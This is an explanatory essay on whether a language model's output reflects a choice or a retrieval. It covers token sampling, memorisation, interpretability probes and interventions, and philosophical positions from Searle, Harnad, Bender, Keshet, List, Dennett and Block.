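# Evidence that an AI model made a choice rather than a retrieval

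## What choosing and retrieving mean for a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, and so do AI agents, which are programs that also take actions such as searching files or sending messages.

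Suppose a model advises a traveller to take the train instead of the plane. It may have compared the two on price and time for this traveller and found the train better. Or it may have reproduced the usual answer from training text in which "take the train" followed many similar questions. The wording could be identical in both cases. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about which observations could tell the two cases apart, and some doubt that a language model can choose at all. Their answers affect whether it makes sense to say a model has agency and goals, and who is responsible for what it does.

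### From a prompt to the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and for any prompt it computes one score for every token in that vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, set out what happens next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

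pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose a toy vocabulary of "train", "plane" and "bus" has scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature leaves the model's scores unchanged but changes the spread of the probabilities as much as doubling the scores would. The probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding takes the total slightly over 1).

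A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects one token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. The computer generates a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 gives "train", one from 0.67 to 0.91 gives "plane", and anything higher gives "bus". The decoder adds the token to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

So two travellers who ask the same question can get different advice only because the random number differed. The plane had the same probability in both runs. A deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers, so anyone who fixes its starting value (the seed), the model, the prompt and the computing conditions will get the same answer every time. A greedy decoder, which always takes the most probable token, needs no random number.

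The variation can still have large effects. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent in which a difference of one token determines whether the agent looks up an order or passes the complaint to a human. A standard model applies the same operations in the same order on each pass through its layers and never branches, so such divergence is not a sign that the network tried out several courses of action and settled on one. Developers can build a search around the model that generates several candidate answers and ranks them, but varied output is no evidence that such a search is running.

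Variation in a model's answers is not by itself evidence of choice, because it can come from the random draw that selects each token after the model has scored the candidates. The draw doesn't show what kind of process produced the scores. Consistent answers aren't evidence of retrieval either, since a chooser with steady reasons would also give the same answer every time. Whether a process that ends in a random draw can count as choosing is disputed.

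### From retrieval to generalisation

Retrieval means producing an output by recalling stored training material, exactly or nearly so. It depends on memorisation, which means a model's weights store specific training material that the model can later reproduce. Recombination, which joins learned pieces in an arrangement that was not learned, is further from retrieval, and generalisation is the furthest. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, describes generalisation as using patterns found in the training data to generate novel outputs.

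*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains memorisation in terms of probabilities. A model has memorised a passage when training has made each next token so much more probable than any alternative that the model can produce hardly any other continuation. It does not store the passage as a disk stores a file. Prompted with a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B produced the whole 304-page book with a 99.2% match. Most of the differences were in formatting and American spelling.

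The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in the training data. Llama wrote a plausible monologue of its own, but gave the narrator the name James Stark and the nickname Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. The names look like recall, unlike the sentences around them, so parts of a single page can fall at different points on the scale. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports a similar mixture in experiments on small language models of a different design. Given a damaged sentence from its training data, a model trained on a large dataset restored some of the original words and replaced others, producing a new sentence.

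The far end of the scale differs from the near end in having a rule for combining things. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) gives the example of a student who has studied kinematics and thermodynamics separately and meets a question that needs both. Looking up old exercises only retrieves each topic separately. To answer the question, the student needs to have learned how the topics fit together or to have stored every combination in advance.

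These boundaries are not sharp, however. Models can assemble a "memory" from training passages that only partly overlap, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), and an earlier survey, *SoK* (2023), states that no clear line divides memorisation from generalisation. Even an exact match with training text can be misleading. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a common test that counts a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 word for word. Some of the passages that passed were counting sequences or repeated phrases, and a model that has learned to count can complete a counting sequence it has never seen. Conversely, a failed attempt to extract a text does not show that the weights lack it, because the prompt may have been the wrong one.

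A correct answer is also weak evidence of how a model produced it. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning" only for a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results of earlier steps. They argue that a model can answer many test questions without such a search. For example, when asked to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, it can recall the phrase "appeal to ignorance". Reasoning in their sense is close to choice because it involves selecting among possible next steps.

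### A minimal definition of choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser with the distinction between choosing and picking. People choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take. They pick when they are indifferent, as with two identical tins on a supermarket shelf. Ullmann-Margalit cites Leibniz, who held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things because a choice must have some reason. According to *The Concept of Picking*, when people have no reason to prefer one option, a causal process unrelated to reasons determines which one they take.

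As a minimal working definition, a system chooses when it compares several options and selects one because of how they compare. This means that it would have selected differently if the options had compared differently, which can be tested, at least in principle. For example, if a model gives the same travel advice after the train fare triples, the fare was probably not among its reasons.

A model could also pass that test by retrieval. The training text may have contained plenty of advice about overpriced trains, and a stored response to the phrase "expensive train" would shift in the same way. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes the point with an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared both paths, used a cached response to a familiar scene, or followed a simple local rule, and an observer who sees only the turn cannot tell which.

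The definition is also too broad. Read literally, it covers a greedy decoder, which compares the scores of thousands of possible tokens and takes the highest. Few people would call that a choice by the model. The scores measure how probable each token is as a continuation, and it is far from obvious that this gives the system a goal or reason of its own. A fuller definition therefore requires the system to select according to its own goals or reasons, and the main views differ on what meeting that condition involves.

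### New and chosen are separate questions

Novelty is the degree to which an output differs from everything in a stated body of earlier material. A model can produce a novel output without choosing it, or choose an output that isn't novel. People often treat novelty as a sign of choice because they assume that a machine that produces something new cannot merely be repeating what it was given.

| | Chosen | Not chosen |
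|---|---|---|
| **New** | An engineer compares two untried bridge designs and builds the lighter one | A computer prints a random string of 20 letters |
| **Old** | A chess player picks a well-known opening because this opponent handles it badly | Someone reciting the alphabet says M after L |

A random string of 20 letters is almost certainly new, because there are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possibilities, but nobody chose it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of only 20 tokens, so a language model can easily produce a new sentence, though measuring novelty in a more demanding sense is a separate research problem. The chess player, by contrast, retrieved an opening that may be centuries old and learned from a book, but chose it by comparing it with other openings and considering a fact about the opponent.

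Evidence that an output is new can count against exact retrieval, but it doesn't rule out recombination or chance. Even if the evidence shows that an output is old, the system may or may not have had a reason to bring it up.

### Looking inside a model

Because the same behaviour could come from different processes, researchers also examine the computation itself. This field is called interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods. Four ideas from interpretability recur throughout the debate.

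Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes a running set of activations for each token and adds its results to it.

A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue or refusing a request. Single units in the network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly look for patterns spread across many units. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if changing it changes the behaviour that goes with the concept.

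A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether particular information can be read from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without some property, such as true and false statements, then trains the classifier on part of the collection and tests it on the rest. A good probing study repeats this with randomly assigned labels. If the probe learns those equally well, its success comes from its own flexibility and is little evidence about the model.

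An intervention changes activations during a run to see whether the output changes. Suppression sets a feature to zero, and steering adds to it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that suppression "suggests necessity" and steering "suggests sufficiency", each only for the inputs tested. Patching copies activations between runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, describes a method that runs the model on an original prompt and an altered one, inserts some activations saved from the first run into a repeat of the second, and measures how far the original answer returns.

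Interventions matter because reading information from a model does not show that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases in which a model had given the wrong answer. The probe recovered the right answer from the final layer with 0.739 accuracy, about 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B into features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the output up to 27% of the time. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe did so 6% of the time, and removing random features 1%.

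Activations can also affect a model's output when probes can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where patching such activations changed the count. Suppressing a piece of information may change nothing even if the model was using it, because a second copy or another route through the network can make up for the loss. A probe that finds a rejected option in a model's activations shows only that information about the option was present. To show that the model made a choice, researchers would have to change how the options compare inside the model and see the selection change accordingly.

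### Three views of what more choice needs

The first view holds that models sample and retrieve but never choose, because a next-token score is a fact about text and nothing in the process belongs to the model in the way a person's reasons belong to the person. The second view holds that a system chooses if ascribing goals and options to it predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, regardless of its internal mechanism. The third view holds that selecting among learned patterns is still choosing, wherever the patterns came from, just as a chess player chooses among openings learned from books.

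Much of the disagreement is about where to look for evidence. Supporters of the second view are satisfied if they can predict the model's behavior from outside, while supporters of the third usually want to find a comparison inside the model that affects the output. People also disagree about what makes a goal or a reason the system's own, given that training put it there, and whether this requires a body, a stake in the outcome or conscious experience. Supporters of the first and third views can accept every probe and patching result and still disagree about this.

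## The view that models sample and retrieve but never choose

People who hold this view accept that language models produce useful and sometimes new text, but deny that the models choose it. A travel agent who recommends the train has an opinion about the journey and can defend or retract it. A model computes which words are likely to follow a question about trains, and the decoder samples from them. On this view, the result becomes a recommendation only when somebody reads it as one.

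Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues formally for this view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026). Keshet concludes that models cannot bear moral responsibility, but spends most of the paper arguing that they lack what a chooser needs.

### Keshet's argument

The first premise is that moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means acting on commitments that the agent can answer for, justify or repudiate. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has acted on a commitment, though a bad one, and can be blamed, unlike someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.

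The second premise is that this kind of agency requires intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, as a thought can be about a dog. It is intrinsic if the thought has meaning for the one who thinks it, and derived if outsiders supply the meaning. Keshet's example of derived intentionality is a thermometer that shows 22°C. The number seems to be about the temperature, but only to people who can read thermometers. A thermometer that shows the wrong number has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own, as when someone who made a promise later recognises having broken it.

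The third premise identifies this agency with free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility. A free action can have causes and be predictable, as long as the agent acts for reasons and regards the action as its own. (Earlier in the paper Keshet defines free will more demandingly, as control "not reducible to external causation alone", which sits awkwardly with this.)

The fourth premise is that transformer-based models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action. They learn statistical regularities among tokens and then sample. Keshet argues that randomness makes the output uncertain but does not give it an author. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) likewise attributes the variation in ChatGPT's answers to random parameters that its developers built in. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

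Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't show that models never choose. A dog that goes to one bowl and ignores another isn't morally responsible for it, but most people would say that the dog chose. A lack of self-attributed action is therefore not enough to rule out choice. Choice might still require intrinsic intentionality, because a system whose states mean nothing to it can hardly have goals or reasons of its own. Most of the case against choice depends on the half of the fourth premise that says models lack intrinsic intentionality.

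Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. Some methods look like deliberation because they generate several candidates and select among them. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. In tree search, a program scores partial solutions and continues the best ones. Keshet replies that these methods select by likelihood, agreement or an external score, and that the model never recognises one consideration as a better reason than another.

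This view seems right about self-consistency, because voting selects the most common answer whether or not it is well supported. The view is less obviously right when a model writes that a step fails, explains why, and tries a different one. The model then computes its next tokens from text that includes the explanation. Experiments can investigate whether the explanation causes the model to change steps.

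### Symbols, meaning and grounding

Keshet relies on two older arguments for the claim that a model's intentionality is only derived. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules specify which symbols to pass out when others come in, based only on their shapes. In time, people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Because he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding.

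A common objection to Searle's Chinese room is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man alone doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room, and still not understand a word. A critic can insist that some subsystem inside the man now understands. Searle finds this absurd and adds that the same reasoning would credit stomachs with understanding, since digestion can also be described as information processing.

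Searle argues that running a program is not enough by itself to produce thought, so his argument applies equally to a model that retrieves and to one that reasons. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he holds that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares learning meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad proposes grounding words in the senses, so that a learner who can recognize horses by sight can use the word "horse" as a name for them. Keshet likens text-trained models to the learner who has only the dictionary. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as circumventing the problem, because they rely on the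 meaning that people had already given the training text and contribute no grounding of their own.

Harnad's paper only partly suits Keshet's purpose. It does not class neural networks, which include language models, as symbol systems, because their connections do not combine according to a formal syntax. It also gives neural networks a likely role in solving the grounding problem. Harnad nonetheless extends the diagnosis to language models in *Language Writ Large* (2024), arguing that ChatGPT does not understand because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. Harnad admits that nobody understands how ChatGPT does so much without that grounding.

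Searle and Harnad also disagree about whether putting the computer in a robot would help. Searle thinks it would change nothing, because signals from the robot's camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols. Harnad thinks a robot would escape the Chinese room argument, because a person who carries out a program by hand does not become the robot's sensors and motors by doing so.

Harnad and Searle's disagreement matters for models that take images and sound as well as text. Keshet argues that the grounding of these models remains limited, citing studies in which text dominates the output and the models underuse images and sound. Engineers could reduce that shortcoming if Harnad is right, but Searle's position implies that the models would understand nothing even without it.

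### Stochastic parrots and approximate retrieval

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the view its best-known slogan. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. The interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) opens with the same definition.

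The slogan draws on an earlier thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which is retold in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026). A hyper-intelligent octopus observes the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It can chat plausibly, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. The man in Searle's Chinese room never fails in this way, so the octopus argument is easier to test. A model that reliably gave good replies in such cases from text alone would count against it.

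Bender has since clarified the slogan and still stands by it. In the October 2024 interview, Bender preferred the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, to any comparison with real parrots, which surely have inner lives. When an interviewer objected that models produce novel text, Bender answered that "stochastic" already covers this, because the model parrots things back but not verbatim. Novel wording therefore doesn't contradict the claim as Bender understands it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article, offers an alternative explanation of apparent reasoning, in which the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning.

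In the 2024 essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Part of the evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, but almost none after Kambhampati's group replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words. The logic of the puzzles was unchanged, so the new names would greatly affect a system that recalled similar plans but not a planner that worked from the logic.

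Later in 2024 the group repeated the test on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The researchers called it a "large reasoning model" to distinguish it from its predecessors, but found that it did much worse on puzzles with long solutions. Kambhampati's later criticism concerns the intermediate text that models produce before their answers. In 2025 the group reported that models trained on deliberately corrupted steps could solve maze problems about as well as models trained on correct ones, and argued against treating such text as a record of thinking. Kambhampati has changed his position in response to new results.

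### Claims that evidence can and cannot test

The sceptic's claim that models do not respond to reasons can be tested, for example by tripling the train fare in the prompt. Because a model samples its output, researchers have to compare many runs or work out what the model would have produced otherwise. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, studies such counterfactuals about what a model would, or might, have produced from a different prompt. An answer that never changes when the reason changes supports the claim more strongly than a changed answer counts against it, because a changed answer could still be a stored response.

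Interpretability research can test whether models represent alternatives before producing one.

The claim that models "only reproduce patterns" is harder to assess because it has several meanings. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot describes a Markov chain rather than a transformer. A Markov chain is a simple program that picks each word from a table of what has followed the previous few words. Rehak describes outputs as variations on a statistically average text, but *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) found that the options models sampled consistently departed from the statistical norm towards an implicit ideal. That ideal may come from training text, so the finding is stronger evidence against the claim that outputs are average than against the claim that they reproduce patterns.

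Rehak also holds that an internal representation of the situation is "not present at all". Freire and colleagues cite counterevidence from a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. If the representation also counts as a pattern because "pattern" covers anything a system acquires in training, then the claim fits every possible result and much of what people learn.

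No behaviour could refute the claim that a model's states mean nothing to it, because Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. Looking inside the model would not settle the matter either, since he allows the program any complexity, including a simulation of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. When critics object that we know other people's minds only from their behaviour, Searle replies that the dispute is about what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, and that what we attribute cannot be computation alone.

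The claim could still be true. Nobody refutes the claim about thermometers by experiment either, and most people accept it. The dispute is partly about what meaning is. Freire and colleagues point out that the parrot argument assumes that meaning connects language with something outside it. In distributional semantics, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which models do learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write.

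### Keshet's replies to objections

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, for instance by saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. An objector might say that a system is an agent if explaining it this way is fruitful. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system does not make its beliefs meaningful to it. This reply works against anyone who distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality. Dennett rejected that distinction, arguing that human intentionality derives from natural selection, so Keshet assumes the point in dispute when replying to him. Keshet would also need a fuller argument to answer the philosopher Christian List, who defends free will by its role in explaining behaviour.

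Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that equivalent inputs and outputs do not show that a system's states are meaningful to it. But functionalists care about the roles of internal states, which can differ between two systems with the same inputs and outputs. Keshet adds that functional organisation is insufficient without intrinsic meaning, but functionalists deny this. Here the defence depends entirely on Searle's argument.

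Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even though it has causes, if those causes include a suitable response to reasons. Keshet accepts this and says that models fail the condition because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. But being governed by correlations doesn't rule out responding to reasons, just as being governed by voltages doesn't stop a calculator from adding. Learned correlations could make a model's output follow the reasons in a prompt, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Keshet also requires that the agent regard its actions as its own, but theories of responsibility differ on this requirement.

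The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Freire and colleagues report that moral competence is hard to evaluate for related reasons, since a good answer may reproduce training patterns and one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. But inconsistency alone proves little, because people are inconsistent too. Researchers could show a model both answers, ask it to reconcile them, and check whether its later advice follows the result. If it did, Keshet could still say that the model did not recognise the principle as binding, but could no longer cite the inconsistency as evidence.

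### Whether training involves sampling

Keshet states that training does not use sampling, which happens only when the model is in use. This is true of the first stage of training, in which the model predicts each token of a human-written text from the actual tokens before it, not from tokens it has sampled itself.

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own attempts. Suppose a model samples eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. If two attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the method then makes the two correct attempts more probable, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25 each. Over many problems, the model comes to favour steps that tend to lead to correct answers, including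 steps it did not copy from a person.

The premise is therefore false of the models to which Keshet extends the argument, and so are two supporting claims. Keshet writes that the training objective captures regularities of language and not truth, but this reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Keshet also says that models learn without generating anything autonomously, but in this training the weights change because of how the model's own attempts turned out. The blog post *polly wants a better argument* makes a similar point against the parrots paper, which defined language models by their training on string prediction. Either the argument doesn't cover today's leading models, or people apply it beyond its premises.

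A defender can correct the sentence and keep the conclusion, since none of the four premises is about how training works. The defender can also point out that developers decide what earns a reward and that the checking program, not the model, compares the attempts, so the model might not care about correct answers at all. This is a fair reply, but a dog trained with biscuits also learns from rewards that someone else controls, and few people conclude that the dog has no goals. The defender has to add that the biscuit matters to the dog and that nothing matters to the model. That may well be true, but the facts about training do little to support it.

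## The view that a system chooses if choice best explains what it does

People say that a dog chose one bowl over another when "it wanted the food in that bowl" explains what the dog did better than any simpler explanation. They usually say this without having examined the dog's brain. Supporters of this view apply the same standard to language models.

The philosopher Christian List works this idea out in detail in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), a paper accepted by the journal *Synthese*. He defines free will as a capacity to choose among alternatives, so his conditions for free will also serve as a test for choice.

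### List's three conditions

The first condition is intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of states. Neither definition involves experience, and List treats consciousness as a separate question. The second condition is alternative possibilities, which means that the system could take more than one course of action. The third is causal control, which requires the system's own beliefs, desires and intentions to be the difference-making causes of what it does.

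A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker who knocks over a vase does not. Courts already draw this distinction without asking whether defendants could have broken the laws of nature or whether they controlled everything that formed their character.

List argues that anyone who ascribes intentional agency to a system has already assumed that it has alternatives. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires usually has three steps:

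1. The agent has several options.
2. The agent evaluates them from the standpoint of its goals, whether slowly and deliberately or fast and by instinct.
3. The agent takes one of them on that basis.

Political scientists explain votes this way, and economists explain purchases this way. Explaining a vote as a choice would make no sense if only one party were on the ballot. Explanations of this kind also address why someone did one thing rather than another, which is what people usually ask.

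For causal control, List uses a pair of counterfactuals. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also perform it.

Suppose a committee member raises an arm to vote yes. The member would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and would raise it again with the same intention at a similar meeting. But the member would usually have raised it even without the exact pattern of neurons that fired, because a slightly different pattern could have carried the same intention. List therefore thinks the intention explains the action better than the neurons do, even though neurons make up the intention.

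The same questions apply to an AI travel agent that books a train, supposedly to save the traveller money. Would it still have booked the train if saving money had not been its goal? Would it also book the cheapest option for a traveller who worded the request differently?

### Dennett's definition and List's evidence

List adapts Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance, in which people predict a system from its physical make-up. For Dennett, a system that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is intentional by definition, and no further condition is needed.

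List thinks that this definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as physicists treat the success of explanations involving gravity as evidence that gravity exists. He compares the evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. On List's version, a system could look like an agent without being one. Keshet replies that having a useful way to predict a system doesn't make the system's beliefs meaningful to it. This reply is therefore more damaging to Dennett's version than to List's.

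Dennett and List also differ over whether free will requires alternatives. Dennett, like the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, argued in some works that it doesn't. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. List answers that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do.

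It is less clear how good an explanation has to be. List (2024), in a draft of *Can AI systems have free will?*, asked whether viewing a system as an agent is "explanatorily indispensable". The final version requires only good explanatory reasons, but adds that the agent explanation should be clearly better than its rivals. Many AI systems could meet the weakest of these standards, but perhaps none would meet the strictest.

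### Martela's claim about existing agents

List offers criteria but leaves open whether any current AI system meets them. In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela (2025) draws on both Dennett and List to argue that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". These agents combine a model with memory, planning and execution units. They can set themselves goals, break the goals into plans and adjust the plans in response to feedback.

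Martela discusses Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone. In a passage that The Debrief quotes, he says the "best (and only viable) way" to explain what both do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on intentions. List broadly agrees with the approach but objects to the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser form of free will.

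Spitenik is an invented drone, so it can illustrate how the conditions apply but can't be evidence about real drones. Voyager is better evidence, though "only viable" seems too strong. If the surrounding program instructs the model to propose a next task, that instruction already explains why the agent always has one. Intentions might explain why it proposed this particular task, but so might stored advice from people who have written about the game. The third condition is easier to test when an agent writes down its goals, because researchers can edit the written goal and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

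### How a deterministic system can have alternatives

A computer running a language model is deterministic, because its complete state at one moment, including the random seed, determines what it does next. It therefore seems never to have an alternative. Most philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism, and some of them drop the requirement for alternatives. List keeps the requirement, so he has to explain how a deterministic system can have alternatives.

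*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of possibility. An action is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature and the complete physical state of the world. It is agentially possible if it is consistent with a coarser description of the agent's beliefs, desires and surroundings. Many physical states can realise the same agent-level state. A wish for coffee, for example, doesn't depend on the position of every atom in the brain.

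The toy travel model from earlier gave "train" a probability of 0.67 and "plane" 0.24. Suppose two computers run it on the same prompt and differ only in the seed.

| Physical state | Next random number | Agent-level state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.41 | A: wants a quick, cheap journey and knows the options | Recommends the train |
| P₂ | 0.80 | A: wants a quick, cheap journey and knows the options | Recommends the plane |

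P₁ can lead only to the train recommendation and P₂ only to the plane recommendation, so both computers are deterministic. But the seed is neither a belief nor a goal, so if the system has beliefs and goals at all, P₁ and P₂ realise the same agent-level state, A. Either recommendation is consistent with A, so both are possible at the agent's level.

An engineer who can read the seed may object that only one outcome was ever possible. Description A omits the seed, which determines the outcome, so "possible" means only "possible as far as we know". Some physicists take this view of quantum mechanics. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, describes the hidden-variables interpretation, on which quantum events look random only because observers don't know some of the variables that determine them.

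List replies that we should take the agent's level at face value, because our best theories of human behaviour operate there. Economists leave atoms out of an account of consumer spending because including them would make it harder to see why people buy less when prices rise, not because data about atoms is lacking. List argues that if the success of these theories is a good reason to believe in desires, it is also a good reason to believe in the alternatives that the theories presuppose. A system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. List accepts that new science could overturn this picture, but such science would also threaten the ordinary practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires.

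Critics object to this view. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, takes the ability to do otherwise to mean that the world could unfold in more than one way given the actual past and the laws of nature. A model's random seed is part of that past. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details affect what is possible for the agent.

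List's reply seems to defeat the quick argument that a computer cannot choose because it is deterministic. But the two computers also show that the second condition establishes little by itself. A tossed coin can also land either way if the description omits the forces on it. List says that agency needs forks among which the agent can choose, and that different possible outcomes of a random process are not enough.

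In the example, the random number determines the recommendation. State A is not a difference-making cause of recommending the train, because the second computer was also in A and recommended the plane. To meet the third condition, the system would need a further state, such as an intention to recommend the train, that made this recommendation nearly certain whatever random numbers came next. Both options could remain open until that intention formed. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models form such a state before they write the word.

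### Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have stored every conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth from one of them.

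The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge says, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

The machine only retrieves answers, but it would pass a behavioural test for choice. If the judge tripled the train fare, the machine would recommend the plane, because the programmers had prepared an answer to that question too.

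Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produced it. He doesn't require the process to resemble a human one, and would accept that Martians whose minds worked quite differently could be intelligent. He also accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own if its makers gave it mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

### Why no real model can be such a table

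The number of possible conversations of 1,000 characters, written with 30 symbols, is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷

Most of these are gibberish, but even without the gibberish there are too many to store. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that English carries about one bit of information per character. That leaves roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

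Other estimates vary with the assumed length and vocabulary of the conversation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Block considers 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer turns and gets about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ for roughly 50 exchanges.

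Shieber also estimates the longest conversation that the largest imaginable table could support. A store as big as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than an atom), would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. He estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. The table would outgrow the store in under 37 seconds, and a universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds.

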